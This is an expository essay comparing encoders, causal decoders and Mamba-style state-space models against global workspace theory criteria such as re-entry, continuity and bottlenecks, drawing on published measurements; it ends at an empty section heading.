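*FlowCut* (2025) argues that, in the vision encoders that supply images to language models, the summary token acts as a relay that broadcasts to the whole image. In the early layers, patches attend mainly to their neighbours and to the summary token, but later they attend to distant patches. The paper infers that the summary token must have passed on information about those patches. If that is right, the summary token has some of the common content and re-entry that the rest of the encoder lacks.

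In other measurements, the summary token plays a smaller part. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) tested how well a simple classifier could recognise an image from different tokens of one large vision encoder. The summary token did worse than the average ordinary patch in the middle layers and overtook the patches only in the final layers. Krishna Kumar measured how central the summary token was to the exchange of information, and the figure fell from 0.502 to 0.004 in the network with the best-organised final vectors. The summary forms gradually, though. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) traced the final summary vector of another vision encoder to contributions from many earlier layers.

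These results come from different networks, and a token can pass on useful information without being the best place to read an image's category. Even if the summary token relayed a lot of information, it would not be a bottleneck, because full attention always lets the patches read each other directly. Content does not have to compete for a place in the summary token to reach the rest of the network.

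### What counts as a part

The tests of content-dependent selection and re-entry turn on what one counts as the parts of an encoder.

Each position computes its query from what it currently holds, so the contents of the store affect what moves next. Once "bank" has taken in "river", its query changes, and in the next layer it may give more weight to "flooded". In this sense an encoder passes the test of content-dependent selection. But this selection applies only to reading within the store. The whole text enters before the first layer and nothing else arrives afterwards, so there is no selection of what gets in.

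If the parts are positions, an encoder also has re-entry. "River" changes "bank" in one layer, and the revised "bank" can change "river" in the next. If the parts are layers, an encoder has no re-entry, because no layer receives input from a later one. Butlin and colleagues raised this objection against transformers in general. Neither choice fits the theory well. The positions exchange information in both directions, but they all apply the same weights within each layer, so they are hardly specialists. The layers have different weights and could specialise, but information flows through them in only one direction.

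### Depth as a substitute for time

Encoders seem to clearly lack continuity. ModernBERT-base passes its vectors through 22 layers, produces its output and stops, then starts the next text with fresh vectors. One possible reply is Dehaene and Naccache's suggestion that a stack of layers could stand in for a stretch of time. This works best if successive layers repeat one process, because each layer would then be the same layer at a later moment, and information would return to the same part.

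In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on vision transformers, which count as encoders because they use full attention. They first compared each token's vectors across all layers and found that neighbouring layers formed a few distinct groups. Similar vectors can come from different computations, so they built a replacement network called Raptor. It has only two to four blocks, each with the structure of one transformer layer, and applies each block several times in a row. They trained it to reproduce the original network's vectors at every layer, because a network trained only on the final answer might reach it differently.

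The original was a 12-layer version of DINOv2, a widely used vision encoder. With two blocks, Raptor used the first for layers 1 to 7 and the second for layers 8 to 12. It classified 81.2 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, against 84.5 per cent for DINOv2. A third block raised Raptor's accuracy to 83.0 per cent. Jacobs and colleagues also swapped layers within DINOv2. Accuracy held steady when they replaced a layer with another from the same group, but collapsed when the replacement came from a different group.

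Raptor did less well at labelling each region of an image, scoring 39.6 with two blocks and 43.0 with three, against 47.5 for the original. This task depends on the vectors of individual patches, which are most of what an encoder stores. Two further details weaken the comparison with a recurrent system. Raptor's blocks receive the number of the layer they are reproducing, so their output depends on that number as well as on the current vectors, although in one comparison this added only 2.5 percentage points. Raptor also reproduced untrained networks better than trained ones, so some of the repetition must come from the residual design rather than from training.

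The most suggestive evidence of a workspace comes from the last layers of a larger DINOv2. In those layers, the updates to the patch vectors increasingly pointed in the same direction and used only about six independent directions, while the summary token's direction changed sharply. The patch vectors still differed from one another, but they were receiving close to the same update. The measurement does not establish whether that update contains information the patches can use.

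A network can also repeat a layer by design. Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, trained a network from scratch that applies a single block 12 times. It reached 77.9 per cent on ImageNet, against 78.9 for a standard network with 12 separate layers and ten times as many parameters. But the vectors have to be wide enough. With 384 numbers per position instead of 768, the repeated block reached only 68.1 per cent, against 78.2 for the standard network, and more repetitions did not close the gap. ALBERT, the language encoder in the rank-collapse experiments, also shares its weights across layers.

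In the network of Byra and colleagues, the same attention heads located the object best around the middle of the 12 steps, while accuracy in naming it rose sharply only after about the sixth step. The weights never changed, so the differences between steps had to come from the contents of the vectors. This is a stronger form of re-entry than an ordinary encoder has, because a part receives the result of its own earlier work and processes it differently.

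Dong and colleagues' experiments suggest that a deep network may behave more like many short processes side by side than like one process with many steps. They trained small transformers to memorise labels, sort letters and find the outermost points in a set, then isolated the routes that information can take through the layers. Routes through a single attention layer reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while the longest routes did little better than guessing. These networks had at most six layers, so the result may not hold for larger encoders.

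Even an encoder that repeats one block has continuity only until the pass ends. Adding one word to the text can change the vector at every position, so the network has to compute them all again, keeping nothing from the first pass. Diffusion language models get round this by running a full-attention network repeatedly over the same draft. An encoder given a whole day's greenhouse records at once could connect the hot morning with the plants that wilted in the afternoon, because every entry can read every other. It couldn't make that connection if the morning's and afternoon's records arrived as two separate inputs, because it would retain nothing from the first when it processed the second.

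## Causal decoders: later positions read earlier ones, never the reverse

Adding one word to an encoder's text can change every vector in the network. A causal decoder avoids this by preventing each position from reading later ones. It can then write a text one token at a time without recomputing earlier vectors, and it has a store that lasts from one token to the next. But most positions can read only part of the text.

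### The mask and the key-value cache

Position i in a causal decoder reads positions 1 to i. In "The bank by the river flooded", the position of "bank" can read only "The" and itself. Its vectors would be the same if the sentence continued "by the church raised its fees", so they cannot indicate which kind of bank the writer means. The position of "river" can read "bank" and combine the two, but the result is available only there and at later positions. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, measure how a small change at one position affects the network's final vectors, and they use the fact that the effect is zero at every earlier position.

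Later tokens can't change the vectors at earlier positions, so the network doesn't have to recompute them. When a new token arrives, each layer computes a query, a key and a value for that position alone. It adds the key and value to the cache and uses the query to read everything stored there. It can then discard the query, because no other position uses it.

A forward pass is one run through all the layers. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), attention heads put information into parts of the residual stream that later layers can all read, "albeit only within the forward pass". The residual stream does not outlast the pass, but the cache keeps the keys and values that each layer computed from it. Apart from rounding, a decoder that writes a hundred tokens one by one ends up with the same cache as one that reads the finished text in a single pass. The boundary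 between passes therefore matters little for what later positions can read.

This gives a decoder more continuity than an encoder. If the greenhouse's morning and afternoon records arrive separately, a decoder can still connect the heat with the wilting, as long as the morning's records are still in the cache. But the network only adds to the cache and never revises what is already there, like programs that can pin new messages to a board but cannot edit or remove old ones.

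The key-value cache is hardly a bottleneck. In a model with 28 layers and keys and values of 1,024 numbers each, every token adds 57,344 numbers to the cache, and no earlier entries have to be removed until the text reaches the model's maximum length.

### Where two contents can meet

The mask reduces the number of positions at which a decoder can combine two contents. The contents of positions j and k can meet only at the later of the two or after it, because no earlier position can read both. A text of four tokens has six pairs:

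| Later position in the pair | Number of pairs | Positions where each pair can meet | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2, 3 and 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 and 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

In a four-token sequence, causal attention allows 10 combinations of a pair of tokens and a position that can read both. Full attention allows 24, because all four positions can read all six pairs.

In a text of n tokens, k − 1 pairs have position k as their later member, and each can meet at n − k + 1 positions. Adding up (k − 1)(n − k + 1) for every k from 2 to n gives (n − 1)n(n + 1)/6. Full attention allows n(n − 1)/2 pairs to meet at n positions, or n²(n − 1)/2 combinations. The ratio of the first total to the second is

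(n + 1) / (3n)

This is 0.417 for four tokens and 0.334 for a thousand, and it approaches one third as the number of tokens grows. If we pick three different positions at random, two to supply contents and one to read them, the mask requires the reader to come last, which happens one time in three.

Adding layers does not change the count, because a position that can reach a content through an intermediary can also read it directly. The mask limits joint access at every earlier position, but the last position can read every pair of contents. The network predicts the next token from that last position, so any two contents can jointly influence the prediction.

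A causal decoder provides less common content than an encoder does, because its positions do not all have the same contents to draw on. An encoder's positions do, although each receives a different mixture of them.

### Nested access and partial unity

Each position in a causal decoder can read everything that earlier positions can. Partial unity would require some pair of contents that no position can read together. The last position can read all of them, so the decoder's unity isn't partial, even though its positions can read different amounts of the text.

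A decoder's limit differs from that of a split brain. Philosophers who discuss partial unity assume that if A is accessible together with B, then B is accessible together with A. In a decoder, access goes in only one direction. If "bank" comes before "river", the position for "river" can read the one for "bank", but never the reverse.

Some decoders have layers with a sliding window, where each position reads only the most recent tokens. This produces partial unity within a layer. With a window of two, position 2 reads positions 1 and 2, position 3 reads positions 2 and 3, and no position reads both 1 and 3. In the next layer, position 3 can get information from position 1 through position 2, but information from more distant positions takes more layers to arrive.

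With a window of w tokens, L such layers can carry information at most L(w − 1) positions, which is 2,540 for 20 layers with windows of 128 tokens. The model cannot combine information from parts of a text further apart than this unless other layers attend further back or the model itself writes some of the text in between.

### Over-squashing at the last position

The last position can read all earlier ones, but its final vector may lose some of that information. This loss, called over-squashing, occurs when a vector of fixed size has to take in too much. The idea comes from research on networks that pass messages around a graph, and *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) is one of several papers that apply it to causal transformers.

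Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, analysed the routes by which a token can influence the last position. Information from an early token can go there directly or stop at any of the positions in between, while information from the last token can only move up its own column. In a text of five tokens and a network with three attention layers, the first token has 15 routes, and the others have 10, 6, 3 and 1. Barbero and colleagues proved that

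influence of token i on the final vector ≤ C × (sum over all routes from i of the product of the weights along the route)

where C is a constant. At each step, the weight is the attention weight, rescaled, plus 1 if the information stays at the same position, because the residual stream carries it along. The result is only an upper limit, and to derive it they treated the attention weights as if they did not depend on the text. Since attention can favour any position, having more routes does not guarantee more influence.

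They also tested Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024. When they asked for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero, it began to answer "one" once the row reached about 300 digits. It did much better at naming the first digit when the zero came at the start. Performance also improved when they added a hint that the answer was not necessarily a one, or when they alternated ones and zeros.

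Causal decoders can also become unable to tell long repetitive texts apart. Barbero and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, if a text's last token is repeated, the difference between the old and new final vectors shrinks toward zero as the text grows. In Gemma 7B, a smaller Google model, the difference approached the limit of the computer's precision with a string of about 50 ones. Inserting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

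In their commentary on Claude, Dehaene and Naccache describe all past tokens as "equally and jointly available" to attention. These experiments cast doubt on "equally". They measure information flow, not a workspace, but they show that the final vector can hold only a limited amount of information. Position and repetition help determine what it loses, so this limit is not much like a competition in which the most relevant content wins. The lost information also remains in the cache, where a later position can read it again.

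### Reading the input twice

If the mask deprives early positions of useful information, showing the model the same text twice should help, because every token in the second copy can read the whole of the first. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, tested this on embeddings, the vectors that software uses to compare texts. They illustrate the problem with three sentences:

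- She loves summer but dislikes the heat.
- She loves summer for the warm evenings.
- Summer is her favorite but not the temp.

The first and third sentences are closest in meaning, but the first two both start with "She loves summer". A decoder produces identical vectors for those words in both sentences, whatever comes next, so averaging over all positions makes the first two sentences look too similar.

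Springer and colleagues asked the model to rewrite a sentence, supplied the same sentence as the rewrite, and averaged only the second copy's vectors. As a check, they compared sentences with identical first halves, using only the vectors from those halves. These vectors could not have distinguished the sentences without repetition. With it, sentences closer in meaning usually had more similar vectors, so information from the second half must have reached the vectors for the first half.

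On a standard collection of embedding tasks, repetition raised the average score of the open model Mistral-7B from 45.88 to 55.07 without further training. Two LLaMA models of different sizes also improved on average, although the smaller one got worse at document search and at classifying pairs of texts.

The last position can read the whole text even without repetition. But without repetition, its vector alone scored only 32.52, well below the 45.88 from averaging positions, most of which see less of the text. When the prompt asked the model to summarise the text in one word, following an earlier method, the score rose to 54.96, almost as high as with repetition. The last position can therefore gather information from the whole text, but how much it gathers depends on the task.

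Training the models to produce embeddings nearly closed the gap, with scores of 64.68 with repetition and 63.98 without. When Springer and colleagues also removed the mask before this training, the score was 64.23, between the two. The model had first been trained with the mask, so this score may underestimate what full attention can do. The gain from repetition may also come partly from the extra computation.

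*Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026), a follow-up, supports this. It found that performance on tasks that label each token improved with every additional copy. Two copies already give each token access to all the others, so the paper suggests that further copies help by giving the network more capacity to process each token.

Repetition also helps chat models. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested versions of Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek without step-by-step reasoning. Repeating the prompt improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and worsened them in none. When the models could reason first, the effect was neutral or slightly positive, perhaps because a model that writes out its reasoning can already revisit the prompt after reading all of it.

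Repeating the whole prompt doubles the cache and quadruples the computation for attention, so *PARTREP* (2026) repeats only selected tokens. A small added network uses vectors from early layers to pick the tokens that were probably hardest for the model to predict, then adds them at the end of the prompt. All later positions can read this short list. The list is somewhat like a workspace's bottleneck, although engineers added a separate component to make the selection.

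### The same network with and without the mask

Most comparisons of encoders and decoders use models that also differ in size and training data. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs matched on both. Their Ettin models come in six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, and were trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. In each pair, the encoder has full attention and was trained to fill in missing tokens, while the decoder has a causal mask and was trained to predict the next token.

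The encoders were better at classification and search. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2, and the decoder with 400 million scored 88.2. The decoders were better on average at text-generation tasks, although the encoders did better on a few that resemble classification, such as multiple-choice science questions.

Weller and colleagues then trained each finished model on the other's objective for up to 50 billion more tokens. The converted decoders hardly improved at judging sentence pairs but improved a good deal at search, where the 400-million-parameter version scored 41.4, just short of the original encoder's 42.2. Converting encoders into decoders worked worse for larger models, and at 1 billion parameters the converted encoder scored more than 6 points below the original decoder on generative tasks.

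Other researchers had found that starting with next-token prediction and then switching to filling in words was better in nearly all cases. Weller and colleagues attribute this result to that study's smaller amount of training (100 billion tokens).

A network can score well on these tasks without having a workspace. The scores also do not isolate the effect of the mask, since the models in each pair also differ in what they learned to predict. But they suggest that the direction in which information can flow during training affects a network in ways that a relatively short period of retraining does not undo.

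### Results that come too late

Information in a decoder also cannot return to earlier layers, a restriction that encoders share within a single pass. Wang and Reid give the example of a prompt that asks for the northern neighbour of the US state with the Space Needle. The model must first work out that the state is Washington and then that its neighbour is Canada.

If a 24-layer network arrives at "Washington" only in layer 20, but looks up facts about borders in layers 10 to 15, the result comes too late for the lookup. Later positions can read it from layer 21 onwards, because attention in each layer reads the previous layer's output, but layers 10 to 15 cannot read it at any position. To use the result in the lookup, the network has to compute it again in an earlier layer.

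*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes only one way for information in the final layer to return to the first. The model can turn its final vector into probabilities for the next token and choose a token, which enters the first layer at the next position. If it writes "Washington", layers 10 to 15 can use the word to look up the border.

The restriction measurably hurts performance. In an experiment the paper cites, Biran and colleagues took intermediate results that had formed too late and fed them back into an earlier layer. This corrected up to 66 per cent of the model's failures on such two-step questions.

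Engineers can remove the restriction by changing the design. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) replaced each layer's separate memory with one vector per past token that combines the token's representations from all layers. Every layer at a later position can read this vector, so early layers can use what later layers computed for earlier tokens. In one test, reducing the memory hurt a standard transformer's performance but not the feedback version's.

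This restriction led Butlin and colleagues to conclude in 2023 that a transformer has no distinct workspace. They first set out the case for one: the residual stream is narrower than the layers that write to it and read from it, later attention heads can carry information from it to other positions, and its contents influence what the layers add next.

Their main objection was that neither way of defining the modules works. If each module belongs to a particular layer, there is no global broadcast, and if modules extend over many layers, they can no longer be separated from the stream that supposedly connects them. But they were considering a single pass, and a decoder makes many passes when it generates text.

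### Whether generated text closes the loop

Dehaene and Naccache see a loop in a model that reads its own output, and this loop lasts as long as the model keeps writing. They point out that a model left to generate text from its own output, with no other task, produces a stream of words that they compare, with reservations, to a wandering mind.

The loop does provide re-entry, because layers 10 to 15 help produce the word "Washington" and then process it at the next position, with the same weights but a different input. The loop also gives a decoder a form of content-dependent selection that an encoder lacks, because the decoder's current contents determine which token enters next. If the decoder can use a search engine, the query it writes can bring in whole documents.

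But the loop carries little information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits, while the vector that produced it has thousands of entries. The rest of that vector does not return to the early layers. This includes contents that the model never writes down, such as some that Anthropic found in Claude's J-space. The decoder resembles a greenhouse whose sensor programs cannot read the board but receive the written report one word at a time.

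The blogger izaktait, in *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, rejects the comparison with a workspace and concludes that J-space is a kind of working memory, because a transformer's layers only pass information forward. *From cacophony to hierarchy* is more favourable to the workspace interpretation, but it points out that the findings about Claude concern a single forward pass, so they do not establish the recurrence that several theories of consciousness require.

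Both objections hold for a single pass, and izaktait explicitly limits the claim about feedback to one processing cycle, but they do not rule out a loop across many passes. In the brain, signals can travel back and forth between the workspace and the specialists before a person says anything, while a standard decoder must produce a token to complete each round. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can complete thousands of rounds, so it comes much closer to re-entry than one that answers immediately.

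It is also unclear whether all these rounds belong to one process. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues raise this question about experience. If a language model were conscious, each forward pass might have its own experience, or a single stream of experience might run through the whole conversation. For access to information, the cache suggests a single process, because each pass reads what earlier ones stored. But the loop back to the early layers begins only when the model starts generating text. While it processes a prompt, even one as long as a book, nothing computed in its last layers can return to its first.

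## State-space models: the past compressed into a running state

Each layer of a state-space model relies on a fixed-size recurrent state for nearly everything about the past, rather than on a key-value cache that grows with the text. This state seems much like the limited, lasting store of global workspace theory, but it consists of thousands of separate parts.

### How a layer updates its state

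For each token, a state-space layer first updates its recurrent state:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

It then reads from the updated state:

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is the layer's input at token t, h_t is the recurrent state after that token, and y_t is the readout. A_t determines how much of the old state is kept, B_t how the input enters the state, and C_t which parts of the state contribute to y_t. The layer processes y_t further and adds the result to the residual stream.

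Earlier state-space models such as S4 use the same A, B and C for every token, so a layer cannot keep one word and ignore the next based on their content. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) allows this by computing B, C and a step size Δ from the layer's input. A stays fixed after training, but its effect varies because the layer multiplies the old state by e^(Δ_t A), where A is negative. A large Δ almost erases the old state and gives the current token most of the weight, while a small Δ leaves the state nearly unchanged.

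Gu and Dao tested this on a task where a network must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among filler. The network scored 18.3 per cent with fixed parameters and 97.0 per cent with input-dependent ones.

### A state of one number

In the simplest case, the state is a single number, A is −1 and B is 1. Gu and Dao proved that the update then becomes

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t

where the gate g_t lies between 0 and 1. The layer computes a number z from its input and sets Δ to log(1 + e^z). The old state's factor e^(−Δ) is then 1/(1 + e^z), which is 1 − g_t.

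Take the inputs 8, 0 and 4, with gates of 1, 0 and 0.5:

| Token | Input | Gate | Calculation | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 × 0 + 1 × 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 × 8 + 0 × 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 | 6 |

A layer with z = 5x − 20 would produce almost exactly these gates. The same layer would also end with a state of almost exactly 6 if its only input were 6. The final state therefore doesn't show which inputs produced it, whereas a decoder's cache would still have separate entries for 8, 0 and 4.

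Real gates never quite reach 0, so old contents fade. If the gate is 0.01 at every token, 37 per cent of a stored item remains after 100 tokens and less than 1 per cent after 500. The released code for Mamba and Mamba-2 also uses an approximation, as Lahoti and colleagues point out, so the weights on the old state and the new input do not add up to exactly 1.

### The argument for a single store

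The worked example shows why a recurrent state might count as a workspace. The more weight the new input gets, the less of the old state remains, so contents compete for limited space. All later tokens draw on the same store, which the layer revises in place, while a decoder only adds to its cache. A state-space model can connect separate morning and afternoon records from the greenhouse if "hot" is still in the state when the afternoon record arrives.

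A state with more than one number can also provide joint access. Suppose a layer has stored "hot" as an 8 in the first of two numbers and "wilting" as a 5 in the second. A later token whose C is (1, 0) reads 8, and one whose C is (1, 1) reads 13, the sum of both. The two contents can't be recovered from the 13 alone, but in Mamba-2 each place in the state holds a list of 64 numbers, from which later steps may be able to separate them.

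Each token computes its own C, so two tokens can take different mixtures from the same state, as the specialists do in the network of Goyal and colleagues. The state has also usually changed between the two readings. A state-space layer therefore passes only the lenient version of the common content test, which requires that all readers have access to the same store.

The running state's continuity also depends on the gates. Gu and Dao point out that Mamba can reset its state where one document ends and another begins. This is useful, but after a reset the state carries nothing over from the earlier document.

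### Thousands of separate states

Each layer has its own recurrent state, which is divided into channels in the original Mamba. In *Transformers are SSMs*, Dao and Gu (2024) introduced Mamba-2, which groups channels into larger units called heads.

The version with 2.7 billion parameters has 64 layers. According to a configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a Mamba-2 model of this shape has 80 heads per layer, each with 64 × 128 numbers.

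| | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parts in each layer | 5,120 channels | 80 heads |
| Numbers in each part | 16 | 8,192 |
| Numbers in each layer | 81,920 | 655,360 |
| Separate parts in 64 layers | 327,680 | 5,120 |
| Numbers in 64 layers | 5.2 million | 41.9 million |

These parts do not exchange content during the update. In the original Mamba, even the 16 numbers within a channel do not mix. *Motif-Mamba* (2026) traces this to the diagonal matrix A, which multiplies each number in the state by its own factor and never adds one to another. Mamba-2 simplifies A further, so all 8,192 numbers in a head shrink by the same factor.

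Dao and Gu use this independence to spread a layer over several chips. Each chip handles its own heads, and the chips combine their results only once per layer, after the heads have read their states. If the state were a single board, every chip would need access to all of it.

The heads in the standard version of Mamba-2 do share B and C. At a given token, they all write to the same places in their states and read from the same places, but each head's state has its own contents. Dao and Gu compared this arrangement with others in small models of about 125 million parameters. Sharing both B and C gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 11.66, compared with about 12.6 when the heads shared their inputs and only one of B and C.

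Once a layer has read out the contents of its 80 heads, it mixes these outputs and adds the result to the residual stream, where later layers can use it. Later layers can't access the layer's state itself, only what it read out for the current token, and earlier layers receive nothing from later ones.

Most parts of the network can directly read only a small share of the 41.9 million numbers, as if the greenhouse had 5,120 small boards and the programs received only summaries of most of them. One could still call the numbers a single state, since together they hold almost everything the network retains when it moves to the next token.

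### How tight the bottleneck is

A fixed size does not by itself make the state a bottleneck, because it may be large enough for everything. Mamba-2's residual stream has 2,560 numbers at each position. An attention layer with keys and values of that width would add 5,120 numbers to its cache for each token, and would reach the size of one Mamba-2 layer's state after

655,360 / 5,120 = 128 tokens

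The six words of "The bank by the river flooded" would take up 30,720 numbers in that cache, less than a twentieth of the size of the state, so a sentence this short creates little competition for space in the state.

The comparison changes a little for whole models. Dao and Gu's transformer with 2.7 billion parameters uses attention in only 32 of its 64 layers, so at the same width its cache would match Mamba-2's full state after 256 tokens. Many decoders use smaller keys and values to save memory, so their caches grow more slowly. The 28-layer model in the previous section stores 57,344 numbers per token and would need about 730 tokens to match that state.

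After that, the cache keeps growing while the state stays the same size. A state-space model's bottleneck is therefore loose for a sentence but very tight for a book. In global workspace theory, by contrast, the limit applies at every moment, even when a person is looking at a simple scene.

### What the gates can read

An LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network from 1997, passes the test of content-dependent selection directly. Its gates use both the new input and the network's previous output, so the same word can produce different gate values depending on what came before.

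Mamba's gates depend on the layer's input but not on the layer's own state. In the greenhouse, a message about wilting would get the same priority whether the board shows "hot" or "frost". This restriction makes training faster. A layer can compute the gates for a whole text in advance, and the update only multiplies and adds, so a computer can process many tokens in parallel. An LSTM has to finish one token before it can compute the gates for the next.

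Two features partly make up for this. One is a short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it. In the original Mamba, the layer computes its gates after this convolution, so they can respond to the last four tokens. As *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes, Mamba-2 applies convolutions to what it writes and to B and C. But its decay factor, which determines how much of the old state survives, depends only on the layer's input at the current token.

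The other is depth, because the second layer's input includes what the first layer read from its state. If the first layer's state contains "hot" when "wilting" arrives, the second layer can receive a vector that reflects both, and its gate can respond to the combination. A stack of layers can therefore pass the test even though each layer alone fails it. But this influence runs only from the states of earlier layers to the gates of later ones.

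Re-entry has the same limit as in a causal decoder. The old state helps form the new one, and this preserves the contents but doesn't return them to the parts that supplied them. A late layer's result can reach earlier layers only if the model writes it out as a token and then reads that token.

### Correcting one content and leaving the rest

Mamba-2's single decay factor per head causes another problem for selection, because it shrinks every number in the head's state by the same proportion. In the earlier example, the state holds 8 for "hot" and 5 for "wilting", and a new temperature reading of 4 should update only the first number. If the head keeps half of its old state and adds half of the new reading, the first number becomes 6, as intended, but the second falls to 2.5 even though the plants haven't changed.

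Some related networks avoid this by using the *delta rule*. The layer first reads what its state holds at the place it is about to write to, then adds only part of the difference:

new content = old content + β × (new value − old content)

With β at 0.5, the temperature again becomes 8 + 0.5 × (4 − 8) = 6, but the plants' number stays at 5. When the state is a single number, this formula is the same as Mamba's gated update, so the advantage appears only when the state holds several items that must be kept separate.

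The delta rule makes what the layer writes depend on what the state already holds, because the state affects how large a correction is needed. This goes some way towards content-dependent selection, but β, which determines how much of that correction the layer makes, normally still comes from the layer's input.

### Tracking a changing situation

Suppose someone in the greenhouse keeps swapping five trays of seedlings between five benches, and a network has to report where each tray ends up. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that S4 and Mamba, with a fixed number of layers, cannot solve this problem for sequences of every length, even though they keep a store that persists through time. The proof assumes a widely held conjecture in complexity theory, and the same limit applies to transformers.

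Tracking the trays is difficult because the order of the swaps matters. Suppose trays a, c and e stand on benches 1, 3 and 5. Swapping benches 1 and 3 and then 3 and 5 gives the order c, e, a, while reversing the swaps gives e, a, c. But Mamba multiplies each number in its state by a series of factors, and a product of ordinary numbers is the same in any order. Mamba can still record some information about order in other ways, such as through its inputs and additional layers, but the proof shows that a fixed number of layers is not enough.

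Merrill and colleagues also trained networks on three tasks, each with 60 possible operations. The first used rearrangements of five objects, the second used addition on a 60-hour clock, and the third was an intermediate case in which the order of operations still matters but the proof does not rule out a solution. They recorded how many layers each network needed to get more than 90 per cent of the test sequences right.

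An ordinary recurrent network solved all three tasks with one layer, however long the sequence. On the two tasks where order matters, S4, Mamba and transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew. Transformers needed at least as many layers as the state-space models and often more, so Mamba may still be better than transformers at approximate tracking.

Merrill and colleagues then changed S4 so that A was a full matrix that depended on the input, which lets the numbers in the state mix. One layer of this version solved all three tasks. The failure therefore comes from the restricted update that makes these models fast, not from the recurrent state itself. The failure also shows that a store can last through time, and so pass the test of continuity, without accurately recording what has changed.

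### Copying and looking things up

A store of fixed size cannot hold an unlimited amount of detail. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turned this into a limit on copying. If a state can take S different values, and a text is a random string of L symbols from an alphabet of D, then

probability of copying the text correctly ≤ S / D^L

A 10-bit state, for example, has 1,024 possible values. There are 456,976 four-letter strings, so a network with this state could copy at most 0.2 per cent of them correctly.

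The states of real models are far larger. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each can store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. At that rate, the 5.2 million numbers in the original Mamba's state could hold about ten million tokens.

In practice the models began to fail much sooner. Jelassi and colleagues gave Mamba models and Pythia transformers an invented phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. When asked to copy 300 tokens of text with the words shuffled, the largest Mamba never succeeded. These are early models, but they show that a network can have enough space without having learned to use it.

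In a separate experiment, Mamba and an LSTM both learned to copy strings of up to 50 symbols, but their accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer. Making the gates depend on the network's own state, as the LSTM does, evidently does not solve this problem.

The result most relevant to a workspace comes from a task in which models had to find a short sequence in a longer string and report what followed it. Models with a fixed state did poorly on strings longer than those in training when the short sequence came after the string, but their accuracy on such strings was perfect when it came first. Jelassi and colleagues explain that a model given the sequence first can store it and ignore everything that does not match.

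If so, the contents of the state do affect what enters it next. In Mamba, this presumably takes several layers working together, because a layer's gates cannot depend on that layer's own state. This process resembles Butlin and colleagues' example of a dinner-party planner who keeps a goal in mind while looking through the fridge.

Poor copying is not evidence against a workspace either. Jelassi and colleagues note that people can memorise only short sequences but can translate whole novels if they can look back at the text. An encoder or decoder with a perfect record of its input is less like a human workspace in this respect, because it keeps everything rather than a selection.

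### What Mamba forgets

If contents compete for a place in the state, it matters which ones are lost. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (December 2025), Hossain, Logan and colleagues tried to find out by rebuilding texts from the state alone. They had a trained Mamba model read a text, then started a second Mamba model from the first model's final state. They trained only the second model, to write out the original text.

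The models had 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the texts were 4 to 256 tokens long. For the smallest model, the overlap between the original and the rebuilt text fell from 98.6 out of 100 at 4 tokens to 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. Larger models generally did better on long texts.

Some kinds of content suffered much more than others:

| Content | Result for the smallest model | Comparison |
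|---|---|---|
| Numbers in news text | 50.8 per cent omitted | 22.7 per cent in the largest model |
| Names of organisations | 35.8 per cent omitted | 12.3 per cent in the largest model |
| Mathematics, 256 tokens | overlap of 41.6 | 69.7 for general web text |
| African American Vernacular English, 256 tokens | overlap of 59.7 | 65.3 for Standard American English |
| Random numbers, 256 tokens | overlap of 0.5 | 66.5 for ordinary text |

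Hossain and colleagues suggest that rarity in the training data is part of the reason. In their sample of that data, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner, such as "the" or "this", appeared about 16,000 times. The model also lost more tokens from texts that it predicted less well.

This is selective memory, but it is not clearly the kind of competition that global workspace theory describes. Predictable text takes less space to store than random numbers because the network can fill in much of it from what it has learned. A greenhouse program that remembered "the temperature is" and forgot the reading would have a bottleneck, but it would have kept the less useful part.

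The method may also overstate the losses, because the second model can fail to recover information the state still contains. The paper is also inconsistent about where in a text the losses fall. Its main text describes earlier tokens as the most often omitted, but a caption reports more errors at later positions.

The models were also tested on a task they had not been trained to do. Mamba learns to predict the next token, which often doesn't require an exact record of the past. A fairer test of selection would give the model its task before the text, as Jelassi and colleagues did, and check whether the state keeps the information needed for that task.

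### What Mamba-3 changes

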